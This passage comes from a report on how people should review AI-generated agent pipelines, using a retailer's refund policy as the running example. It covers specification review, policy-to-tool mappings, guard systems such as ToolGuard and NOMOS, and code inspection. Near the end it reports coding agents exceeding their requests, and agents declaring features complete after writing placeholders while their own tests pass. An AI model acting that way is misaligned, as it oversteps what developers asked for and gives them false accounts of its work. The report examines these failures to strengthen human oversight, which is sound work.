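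Infobip, a cloud communications company, also puts most of the human effort at the start. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases: research, planning, task definition and implementation. During research and planning, an engineer works closely with the agent, validates its findings and reduces their discussion to the decisions worth keeping. Each task then gets acceptance criteria and a method of validation, and the agent implements the task with less supervision.

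The Infobip team gives two reasons for this order. In its experience, mistakes in research carry over into plans and code, and correcting generated code can leave it bloated and fragile. The team also found that the special planning modes in coding tools push an agent to finish a plan before anyone understands the problem. These are practitioners' observations, and Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves note that no established metrics exist for judging whether such a workflow beats just handing the task to an agent.

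### Does one bad line in a plan spoil hundreds of lines of code?

Much of the advice to review early relies on the claim that early mistakes multiply. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Dex Horthy (2025) argued that a bad line of code is only one bad line, while a bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a bad line of research, meaning a misunderstanding of how the existing software works, can lead to thousands. Horthy founded HumanLayer, which sells tools for this way of working. Infobip's workflow extends the method in his essay, so the company's experience is not fully independent support.

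Horthy did not count bad lines or trace them to their sources, so his numbers are best read as illustrations. His evidence is a few episodes from his own work. In one, an agent researched a reported bug in BAML, a programming language whose code Horthy had never worked on, and concluded that it was not a bug. Horthy read the research, rejected it and ordered a new version. This led to a fix that a maintainer approved the next morning. He also had an agent write a plan without research. He says that plan would also have worked, although it fixed the bug in a less suitable place.

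In another episode, Horthy and a colleague spent seven hours trying to remove one set of dependencies from a Java library and failed. The research had not followed the dependencies far enough, which fits his claim that poor research wastes a lot of effort. Horthy concluded that the job needed an expert in that codebase, and neither of them was one. This suggests that reviewing research helps only if the reviewer knows the subject.

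How far an error spreads depends on how the artefacts are connected. Each ambiguous decision point in the Amazon SOP affected only one tool, because the pipeline built a separate tool for each. The shared faults that Mastouri and colleagues found, by contrast, disabled most or all of the sampled tools for an API. The head of refunds should therefore check definitions that many rules use, such as "delivery date" or "faulty", before rules that affect a single product.

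Horthy no longer treats early review as a replacement for reading the code. In the 2025 essay, he had stopped reading every line of code and treated the specification as the main record of what the team was building. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, tells teams to bring back human code review and to settle decisions earlier so that the review goes faster. HumanLayer had tried working without reading the code. When a team works this way and an agent cannot fix a fault, an engineer has to learn months of unfamiliar code while users wait.

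His estimate that 30 minutes of planning saves hours of review is also a practitioner's judgment. He acknowledges that existing benchmarks cannot prove his wider claim that models let code quality decline over time. The revised advice is still more cautious than the original because teams that follow it do not rely on the plan alone.

### Reviewing a plan

A specification states what the agent must do, while a plan lists the steps and files the pipeline will use to build it. An engineer usually has to review the plan, and its length can make the review pointless. *QRSPI*, a set of notes on Horthy's later method, reports his view that reading a 1,000-line plan saves no time for someone who did not help write it, because they still have to check it against the code. The notes recommend reviewing a design discussion of about 200 lines, when changing direction still takes little work.

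According to the same notes, about half of users got unusable plans unless they told the model to begin with its open questions. The figure is second-hand and has no reported method, but the practice takes little effort to try. The head of refunds could answer ten questions about the policy before the pipeline writes a plan, and an engineer could then check that the plan is consistent with her answers. Pandey's team also required every plan to list the existing components it would reuse, which lets a reviewer check a step without searching the whole codebase.

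### Requirements that people discover by building

One objection to reviewing the specification first is that people often find out what they want only when they see something run. The Amazon study partly supports this. The researchers could tell which four decision points needed attention because the tools for them kept failing.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a system built around the same idea. A runbook is a set of instructions for diagnosing and repairing faults in a service, and D'Antonio and Xie argue that nobody can write a complete one. They gave a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services an agent that read the runbook and commented on each new incident. In the second half of the study, another agent compared each comment with what the engineers did, then proposed changes to the runbook for them to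 review.

The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks. The runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 76,000 in the first eight weeks, before the second agent began proposing changes. The text scored slightly lower on a rough statistical measure of specificity, although D'Antonio and Xie doubt that the measure captures vagueness well. Incidents took less time to resolve late in the first half, but resolution times varied widely in the second half, and there was no comparison team. The study shows that engineers can do this kind of review as part of their normal work, but it doesn't show that the runbook became clearer.

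The objection is weaker when generating a draft takes little computation. Amazon's pipeline used about 800,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, to produce all 44 tools. The retailer could generate several rough versions of its refund agent, run them on last year's returns without issuing refunds, and show the head of refunds where their decisions differ. Each difference would point to a rule that might be ambiguous, and a real customer's return is easier to judge than a written rule. This test would miss any rule that every version misinterprets in the same way.

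People can also keep the first review short. In Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy warns against trying to perfect a plan. He would rather spend ten minutes on an outline that has an 80% chance of being right, then another ten on the next level of detail. At Infobip, an engineer who finds during implementation that a task is badly defined rewrites the definition instead of patching the code.

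Before generation begins, the head of refunds should settle the rules on large payments, legal rights and other decisions that are hard to reverse, because finding gaps in these rules by experimenting on real customers would do too much harm. She can leave the wording of messages to the first draft.

### What this check cannot see

Several kinds of defect can remain after an expert approves every line of the specification. Most of the examples below come from the Amazon study.

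- The data may not mean what the rule assumes. One SOP step referred to events that were currently active, but the data source reported a running total. The tool passed its offline tests, and the mismatch came to light only when a monitoring agent flagged how often the tool returned "true" in production.
- The data may change after the review. Another source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75. The SOP was as correct as before.
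- The code may depart from a clear rule. Models that wrote tools from the text alone often rounded a value before comparing it with a threshold, which can change the answer when the two are close.
- The reviewer may fill a gap from memory without noticing it. A new employee or someone from another department is more likely to ask what the text means.
- Staff or a model may change the text after approval, which is the same risk as with CNOE's overlays.

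## Checking the mapping instead of the code

After the head of refunds approves the specification, the pipeline maps the approved rules to the retailer's systems. Whether she can judge this mapping depends on what each row contains. If a row only pairs "rule 17" with the name of a tool, she has no basis for disagreeing with it.

### What a row should contain

A language model can draft the rows from the policy, the descriptions of the tools and a description of the stored data. For a person to review a row, it needs six parts:

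- the source clause, in the policy's own words
- the target, which is the tool and argument (or the data field) that will carry out the clause
- the condition the software will check, in plain language
- the scope, which is what the condition counts over (one call, one order, one customer) and when the check happens
- a passing case, in which the agent may go ahead
- a failing case, in which the agent must stop

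An engineer has to check the target, and the head of refunds can judge the rest. The same layout works for three kinds of mapping.

| Kind of mapping | Example | An error that looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rule to tool | An approval limit, tied to the amount in the refund tool | The limit applies to each call instead of each order |
| Procedure step to tool | "Confirm that the parcel came back", tied to the parcel-tracking tool | The step runs after the refund instead of before it |
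| Data field to data field | The delivery date in an old order system, tied to the delivery time in a new one | The new field uses a different time zone |

When the source is a procedure, each row covers one step, and the scope has to include what must happen before that step. If a step has no matching tool, such as using judgment when a customer is upset, its row should stay in the table with an empty target so that someone decides whether a person will keep doing it.

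The third kind appears when an organisation moves data between systems, and matching field names can make its errors hard to see. Suppose the old order system stores the delivery date in local time and the new one uses Coordinated Universal Time. A parcel that arrives in California at 11 p.m. on 1 March then counts as delivered on 2 March, and the customer gets an extra day to return it. Both fields hold dates, so code that copies one into the other runs without an error. A reviewer would notice the change only if the row showed a sample value before and after the move, preferably from late in the evening. She may also find a row that no conversion can fix, such as an old status code that staff used for both returned parcels and parcels refused at the door.

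### A refund limit that looks right in the code

Suppose the policy requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500 per order. The pipeline generates the row in the middle column below.

| Part | Generated row | Corrected row |
|---|---|---|
| Source clause | Refunds over $500 per order need a manager's approval | The same |
| Target | Refund tool: amount | Refund tool: amount and order number, with a lookup of earlier refunds |
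| Condition | The amount is over $500 | The amount plus earlier refunds is over $500 |
| Scope | Each call | All refunds on the order |
| Passing case | A refund of $300 | A first refund of $300 |
| Failing case | A refund of $600 | A second refund of $300 on the same order |

Under the generated row, a customer who returns two $300 coats from one order gets $600 without a manager seeing it. The code contains the test "amount > 500". An engineer reviewing that line would find the number and comparison correct, since a refund of exactly $500 needs no approval. If the pipeline turns the row's two cases into tests, the code passes both. The line doesn't mention orders, so to catch the error the engineer would have to remember the policy's wording and realise that the agent can call the tool twice for one order. Someone reviewing the row would see "per order" and "each call" a few lines apart.

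In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a cumulative sum violation. In their example, a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each purchase passes its own check, but the total is $270. They argue that a check limited to one step cannot detect the problem, however accurate it is, because no single step contains the total. Their examples are invented, but the argument is a logical one and doesn't depend on measurements.

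They also describe a check that comes too early. An insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks the account at $210,000, but a later document adds $75,000 and nothing checks the new total. A refund agent could make the same mistake by checking a $480 refund and then adding $40 for return postage. The scope should therefore include when the check happens.

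The two cases in the generated row are poor tests of scope because they have the same result under several readings of the rule. The table below compares three readings.

| What the agent does | Limit per call | Limit per order | Limit per customer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $600 | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Two refunds of $300, same order, same day | No manager | Manager | Manager |
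| Two refunds of $300, same order, a week apart | No manager | Manager | No manager |
| Two refunds of $300, different orders, same day | No manager | No manager | Manager |

Only the third sequence has a different outcome under the correct reading than under either of the others. For any rule with a limit, the head of refunds can ask the pipeline for a case that would come out differently if the scope were wrong. She can tell from experience how that case should come out, even if she would have skimmed past the words "each call".

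The corrected row also shows that the refund tool needs information about earlier refunds. If the order system cannot supply it, the retailer has to change the tool or have a person approve more refunds.

### How ToolGuard makes its mapping, and who reviews it

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system built around this kind of mapping. It turns a policy document into guards, pieces of code that run just before an agent uses a tool and stop the call if it would break a rule. A guard can read the call's arguments and the conversation so far, and it can call other tools that only look things up. It could therefore enforce a refund limit per order if one of those tools listed the order's earlier refunds.

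A language model builds the mapping in several passes:

1. For each tool, it lists the rules that apply, with a description and the supporting passages from the policy.
2. It looks again for rules it missed.
3. It splits compound rules into single conditions and merges duplicates.
4. It sets aside any rule that a guard could not check with the information available, and records why.
5. It corrects the references to the policy.
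6. It writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it.

An expert can then review the result and change, add or remove rules and examples. On screen, she can highlight the relevant sentences for each tool and see which parts of the policy no rule covers yet.

The paper labels this review optional, but the software's documentation, PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, explains that writing the rules and writing the code are deliberately separate steps because a language model's output varies and a person needs to review it. The software doesn't require anyone to stop for the review, though, and the documentation's example passes the rules straight from one step to the next. The example also uses a short mode that skips the search for missed rules, so a team that copies it would lose that search as well as the review.

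Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, includes ToolGuard but has users review the generated code instead of the earlier mapping. In Langflow's walkthrough, which enforces a discount policy at a clinic, the user reviews and approves the code before the guard takes effect. That suits a developer, but a clinic manager who knows the discount rules would have to read Python to check that the code follows them. ToolGuard can therefore support review of either the mapping or the code, depending on how a product presents it.

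Zwerdling and colleagues tested the mapping on an airline's customer-service policy and 14 tools from a public benchmark. One researcher wrote the correct mapping by hand and two others refined it. The best model overall, GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.88, so 88% of the policy passages it attached to a tool belonged there. Its recall was 0.77, so it missed 23% of the passages it should have attached. The researchers consider recall more important, because an expert can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one.

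Longer documents made the mapping worse. A score that combines precision and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the team appended unrelated retail policies to the airline's. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but the retailer should still give the pipeline only the refund policy rather than the whole staff handbook.

### Errors that software can find first

Some wrong rows can be spotted without knowing the policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted such errors in rules that a language model drafted from two customer-service policies. NOMOS collects candidate rules from five runs of the model, applies fixed checks, and then keeps the candidates that most runs agree on.

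| | Airline policy | Retail policy |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired or rejected by structural checks | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Rules left after merging duplicates and dropping unstable candidates | 10 | 5 |

The worst error came from the retail policy's requirement that agents authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have got past that point. The software repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

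In the airline policy, a rule requiring the customer's confirmation covered eight tools that only look up or calculate information, so an agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Other candidate rules depended on an argument the tool did not have, or on a login in a system with no login tool.

The checks compare each rule with lists of tools, arguments and conditions, and they take milliseconds. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. Six of the 91 candidates from a larger model still relied on an argument that the tool did not take. Software should run checks like these before the head of refunds sees the mapping. Otherwise, she will spend her time on faults that an engineer's script could have removed.

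### Errors of meaning

The structural checks cannot establish that a condition matches the meaning of its clause. One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights. NOMOS tied this clause to the tool that updates the flights in a reservation, and the rule passed every check. But the same tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy passengers, so the rule blocked some customers who only wanted to upgrade. The researchers examined 15 refusals under this rule and found that four were wrong.

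The researchers had also written a set of rules by hand, but it contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Another model found the mistake by reading the full policy alongside the refused calls. A mapping review would catch it only if an engineer mentioned that the tool does two things and someone else remembered that the policy treats them differently.

A rule can also be backwards. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. An early version of the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. This rule passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule against recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An organisation with no recordings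 could catch it from the row's failing case, because anyone in the billing department would object to "the customer's bill is overdue, so the agent must not ask for payment".

A reviewer who reads one row at a time can miss conflicts between rows. In NOMOS, two rules can both pass the login check even though each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. In the refund case, one row might forbid opening a customer's record until a refund request exists, while another forbids creating the request until the agent has opened the record. Rows that control the same tool should be grouped together in the table.

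A mathematical proof does not remove the need for this review. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote agent policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their software permits a tool call only when the formal rules allow it. For three customer-service policies, a model drafted the formal rules and people reviewed and corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean.

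Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made when turning the written policy into formal rules. If someone had formalised the refund limit as a per-call limit, LEANGUARD would prove that it enforces a per-call limit. Two of their rules were stricter than the written policies, and in testing the system stopped 164 calls that would have gone through without those rules. Their reviewers also needed to be able to read Lean, so the head of refunds could not have reviewed the rules unless someone translated them back into plain sentences and cases.

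### SAP's two review gates

For a long procedure, an expert can check the outline of a mapping before the details exist. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee did this at the business-software company SAP when they built 208 test scenarios for systems that coordinate many agents (*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, 2026). Each scenario links a business request to the agents that should handle it.

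A language model first drafted a plan specifying the type of scenario, the agents expected to take part and the pattern of calls. A person who knew the business area reviewed the plan and sent it back until it was acceptable. The model then wrote the details, including the exact request, the facts each agent should need before answering, the answer it should give and the timing of events. A second review covered those details. The reviewers were the researchers or SAP's product experts.

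One scenario involves introducing a new thermal paste for computer chips. The request must pass through six agents in order, starting with the one that develops the recipe and ending with the one that checks the mixing equipment. The search for suppliers has to come before the chosen supplier is registered. A product expert can tell from the list of agent names whether a step is missing or out of order. The 208 scenarios contain 1,051 expected agent calls, about five each, and each agent needs its own set of details. If the expert rejects a bad plan at the first gate, those details don't have to be written or read.

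The description of the gates gives no rejection rates or review times, so we don't know how many errors each gate caught. The gates also protected test cases, where a mistake distorts a measurement but does not send anyone money. The retailer could still copy the order of the gates. The head of refunds might first approve a list of which rules apply to which tools, and review conditions and cases only after that list is right.

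### Rules that never get a row

The most serious weakness of a mapping review is that an omitted rule has no row for the reviewer to check. If the pipeline drops the rule that sale items are not returnable, the head of refunds could approve all 39 remaining rows correctly and still release a faulty agent.

ToolGuard's recall suggests how common this could be. If each of the retailer's 40 rules needed one link to a tool and the model missed 23% of the links, about nine rules would have no row. Yu and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in another system, AgentSpec, where rules written by a language model had a precision of about 96% but a recall of about 71%. NOMOS drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the other sections may have contained nothing a tool check could enforce. But the compiled retail rules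 also didn't cover which card or account may receive a refund, and a refunds department would want a rule for that.

The remedy is to work from the policy to the table, checking that each of the 40 rules has at least one row or a written reason for having none. ToolGuard does part of this by listing the rules it set aside, with explanations, and more of it by screening for uncovered text. Yu and colleagues' FORGE system combines manual review with automatic checks that the formal rules cover the source clauses and follow from them.

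The screen can still show a sentence as covered when one of its requirements has no row. For example, a sentence might require approval for large refunds and also require the money to go back to the original card. If a row about approval cites the whole sentence, a reviewer could miss that the card requirement has no row. The pipeline should split such sentences before anyone checks coverage.

A rule may also have a row for only one tool when it needs rows for several. The retail policy in the NOMOS study required the customer's confirmation before changes, but the compiled rule left out the tool that changes a customer's address. In the refund case, money might leave through the refund tool, a store-credit tool or an order cancellation that triggers a refund. The head of refunds and the engineer should list every tool that can pay a customer and check that the $500 limit applies to each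 one, which takes little time with 12 tools.

Some rules do not belong in this kind of mapping. ToolGuard can stop an agent from making a forbidden call, but it cannot make the agent issue a refund that the policy requires. LEANGUARD checks tool calls and cannot control what the agent tells a customer. The retailer needs to list rules such as "explain the reason for a refusal" separately and test them by watching the agent's behaviour.

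An expert can miss errors even in a complete table if she skims it, which is a form of automation bias. Forty rows with the same layout and mostly correct entries are easy to approve without thinking. Concrete cases help because she has to make a decision about a customer in each one. But generated cases often repeat the mistake in the row, as the $300 and $600 refunds did, so she should add a few of her own.

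### Code that departs from an approved row

Approving the mapping is useful only if the code follows it. ToolGuard turns the examples in each row into tests, writes the guard, and repairs the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The expert can therefore change the code without reading it. If the head of refunds adds the second $300 refund as a failing case, the "amount > 500" version no longer passes the tests, and the pipeline has to revise it.

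But the tests do not guarantee a correct guard. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 further tests by hand for the six tools that change bookings. Guards built from the hand-made mapping passed 82% of them on average, and guards built from the model's mapping passed 75%. So a perfect review of the mapping might have raised the pass rate by about seven percentage points, but 18% of the tests would still have failed because of the code.

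This result suggests that reviewing only the mapping is not enough. But many of the failures involved guards that broke down partway through and so blocked requests they should have allowed. Running the code on permitted cases exposes this fault if the cases cover what customers ask for. A wrong scope is harder to detect because the generated tests have the same error. Zwerdling and colleagues also test each rule in isolation, which makes the model's work simpler but leaves conflicts between rules untested.

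The retailer can make it easier to find where the code departs from the approved rows. ToolGuard writes a separate function for each rule, so an engineer can compare one row with one function instead of searching through a whole tool. Someone other than the code-writing model can also prepare a few tests from the approved rows and keep them out of the repair loop.

NOMOS avoids most of the translation by enforcing the approved rule directly. Each rule is a line of data that names a clause, a condition and the tools it controls, and a fixed program reads that line before every tool call. The conditions come from a vocabulary of 34, which people write and check once for each area of business. A reviewer who approves the line has therefore approved the rule in force, provided the conditions work as described. However, the vocabulary limits what a rule can express. If nobody has written a condition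 for "total refunds on this order", the compiler cannot state the correct limit and may use the closest available condition instead.

The code can also become out of date when the mapping changes. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a mode that reuses guard code from an earlier run to save time. In that mode, a corrected row in the mapping has no effect until someone regenerates the code. The release record should therefore name the version of the mapping that produced the code.

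### Is reading the mapping better than reading the code?

ToolGuard offers both review points, but Zwerdling and colleagues did not compare them. They did not measure how long an expert takes to read the mapping or how many errors she finds. In their main result, the fully automatic pipeline raised the success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 tasks where a customer asks for something the policy forbids. This shows that guards can help, but it does not show what a reviewer would add.

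The NOMOS study offers a little evidence on how well people do this kind of work. Its researchers originally wrote 25 reference rules by hand, and at least 3 were faulty, although the researchers had studied the policy closely. Besides the rule that wrongly blocked cabin changes, later checks found two retail rules that missed part of their clause, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Writing rules differs from reviewing them, and the researchers were not airline or retail staff, so this figure is only a weak guide to how many errors the head of refunds would miss.

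The case for reading the mapping first depends on which errors it makes visible. The mapping's refund row shows the policy's wording beside the software's interpretation of it, while the code contains only the interpretation. The case is therefore strong for wrong scopes, fields and conditions, but weak for faulty logic and missing access checks, which a mapping does not show.

The retailer could test the argument by extending the planted-error trial described earlier. Someone outside the review would generate code from the altered mapping and confirm that each error, including a deleted row, carried through to the code. The head of refunds and one engineer would then review the mapping while another engineer reviewed the code. All three could consult the policy. The retailer would compare how many planted errors each review found, how much staff time it took and how many correct rules it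 questioned.

Such a test compares different people as well as different artefacts, but the retailer faces the same choice, because the head of refunds cannot review the code. If the code reviewer found most of the planted errors in a similar amount of staff time, the retailer would have much less reason to build its process around the mapping.

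## Checking the generated code

The head of refunds can approve every row of the mapping and still get a tool that pays the wrong amount, because the code may contain faults that no row describes. An engineer has to read the code to find these faults. With the approved mapping for reference, she works out what each part should do, follows the data through every branch, and then approves the code or asks for changes.

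### What only the code shows

Each fault below could arise under a correct mapping.

| What the engineer looks for | Example in the refund tools |
|---|---|
| Missing values | An order has no delivery date. The code reads the blank as 1 January 1970, so the agent refuses the return |
| Rounding | The code rounds $500.40 to $500 before comparing it with the limit, so no manager sees the refund |
| Permissions | The tool that looks up orders uses an account that can also change prices |
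| Security flaws | The code pastes a customer's message into a database command, so a carefully worded message could retrieve other customers' records |
| Undeclared side effects | The tool that checks whether a refund is due also emails the customer |

A test can expose any of these faults, but only if somebody thinks of the case, so it helps to have an engineer read the code as well. If she sees that the delivery date can be blank, which nobody had considered, she can ask the head of refunds what should happen then.

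Agents can add things that nobody requested. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 working sessions and classifies the episodes in which an agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. In about 10% of those episodes, the agent went beyond the request, for example by adding infrastructure or by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. Agents can also do less than they report. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents declared features complete after writing only a placeholder, and the tests they had written all passed.

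The evidence on security is mixed. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that when developers left nearly all the writing to an agent, a scanner found new vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's and found no type of vulnerability that was more common in agents' work overall. Agents left passwords or keys in 0.9% of their pull requests, compared with 2.2% for people, but the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. The retailer would learn more from scanning its own code than from either paper's averages.

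### Reading speed

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in 1976. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists their six stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and says inspections take up to 3% of a project's total effort.

Later researchers compared how fast inspectors read with how many errors they found. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several such results, including those of Basili and Perricone and of Russell. All concern code written by people. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

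| Source of the figures | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Faster readers found fewer errors per line, but about as many per hour in Russell's figures. At those rates, an engineer with four hours could skim all 3,000 lines of the refund code and find 24 errors, or read 600 lines slowly and find 22. If errors in some parts of the code would do far more harm than errors elsewhere, she should spend the four hours on those parts.

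These figures count errors found, so they do not give a detection rate. The inspectors may also have slowed down for code with more errors, which would exaggerate the effect of speed. The evidence on module size is even weaker. Barnard and Price reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller, but *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* notes that no experiment had varied module size systematically.

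The usual advice is to read 100 to 200 lines an hour for no more than two hours at a time. At that speed the refund code would take 15 to 30 hours, well above the ten hours assumed earlier. People often read faster. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) recorded about 630 lines an hour, although that count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to particular parts of the code.

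The time estimate for reviewing the mapping may also be too low. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* gives the best inspection speed as about one 300-word page an hour. If the 40 rows contain 2,000 words, reading them would take nearly seven hours instead of 80 minutes. If reviewers read the code at 150 lines an hour and the detection rates stay the same, the mapping review would take 114 minutes per defect and the code review 343. The mapping review would still take less time per defect, but by a factor of three instead of seven.

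Adding reviewers catches more errors, but not all of them. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites an analysis of more than 6,000 inspections in which teams of four found 29% to 108% more errors than teams of three, depending on reading speed. It estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of all errors.

### What reviewers comment on

Most companies have replaced formal inspections with a lighter process, in which a colleague reads each pull request and leaves comments. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in 2013, again with code written by people. According to Monperrus's summary, developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but most of their comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about what the code was for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Beller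 and colleagues, who found that only 15% of the changes made after review affected how the software worked, while the rest improved its structure or documentation.

These shares do not measure how many defects the reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds the only serious fault in a change and also suggests nine better names has missed no serious faults, though only one in ten of her comments is functional. But the figures suggest that an engineer without specific instructions will spend much of her time on readability, and much of that effort is wasted if the pipeline regenerates the code every month.

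### How well people find faults in agents' code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six functions. Two were correct, two contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two contained a silent fault that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

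| Group or condition | Silent faults corrected |
|---|---|
| All participants | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Last three tasks, after seeing their earlier results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Their confidence was a poor indicator of success, as they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

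The experiment measured people checking an agent's work on their own task, and an independent reviewer might do better or worse. The functions were small, and seven advanced programmers are too few to give a precise rate. Still, 39% is far too low for a final check on payments. The 50% that the worked example assumes for coding errors looks reasonable for a skilled engineer but optimistic for a beginner.

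Telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code may not make them read it more closely. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% on one complex passage, but their eyes moved in steps as large as those on unlabelled code. The researchers interpret this as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults participants found.

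The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and seven participants treated that prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. An engineer could check generated code against a mapping row in the same way.

Experienced developers also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

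### What people understand of code they did not write

Reviewers normally ask the author about unclear code, but that may not work if the author only prompted an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

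The students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood less of the code. They correctly picked out their own code from two equivalent versions 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. They identified the purpose of a passage 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot group. The two groups did about equally well at predicting how a change in the code would affect the website.

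Afterwards, everyone had to extend their own program with only the chatbot to help, and the groups scored about the same. The analysis suggests that the agent group started with better code, but that their weaker understanding cancelled out the advantage. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain the difference.

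The study included only students working on one small website with an agent based on the older GPT-4.1 model, and it measured how well they understood the code, not how well they could find faults in it. Even so, the retailer should not assume that whoever ran the pipeline can explain the code it generated. The students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, so the engineer could start by asking that person which parts they can explain.

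### How experienced developers supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working in unfamiliar areas, monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output but did not necessarily read the code. The last wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations.

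The retailer's engineer resembles the nine in her knowledge of software and the three in her knowledge of refunds. Fifteen survey respondents considered agents unsuitable for business logic or work that needs domain knowledge, while two considered them suitable. Eight ruled them out for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and nobody disagreed. The respondents were active in AI projects on GitHub, so their doubts don't come from hostility to the technology. But the survey ran from August to October 2025, and newer agents may have changed some minds. The study also describes what developers did but doesn't measure how many faults they caught.

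### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review every change. He lists four goals of code review (finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes) and argues that agents can serve each at lower cost. He also argues that having people review agents' code will not work, because reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and cannot keep up with the volume. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

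He presents no new experiment, and some of his evidence is indirect. He notes that agents solve most tasks in a well-known benchmark of software problems, but writing a fix is a different skill from noticing that someone else's fix is wrong. The two studies he cites to show that AI reviewers match trained people date from 2022 and 2023.

Review agents find many defects, but different models tend to miss the same ones. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. Three of the agents found 78%, 75% and 74% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses were unrelated, all three would have missed only about four of the same vulnerabilities, but every agent in the test missed the same 23. Monperrus recommends combining several models, which helps, but less than their separate scores suggest.

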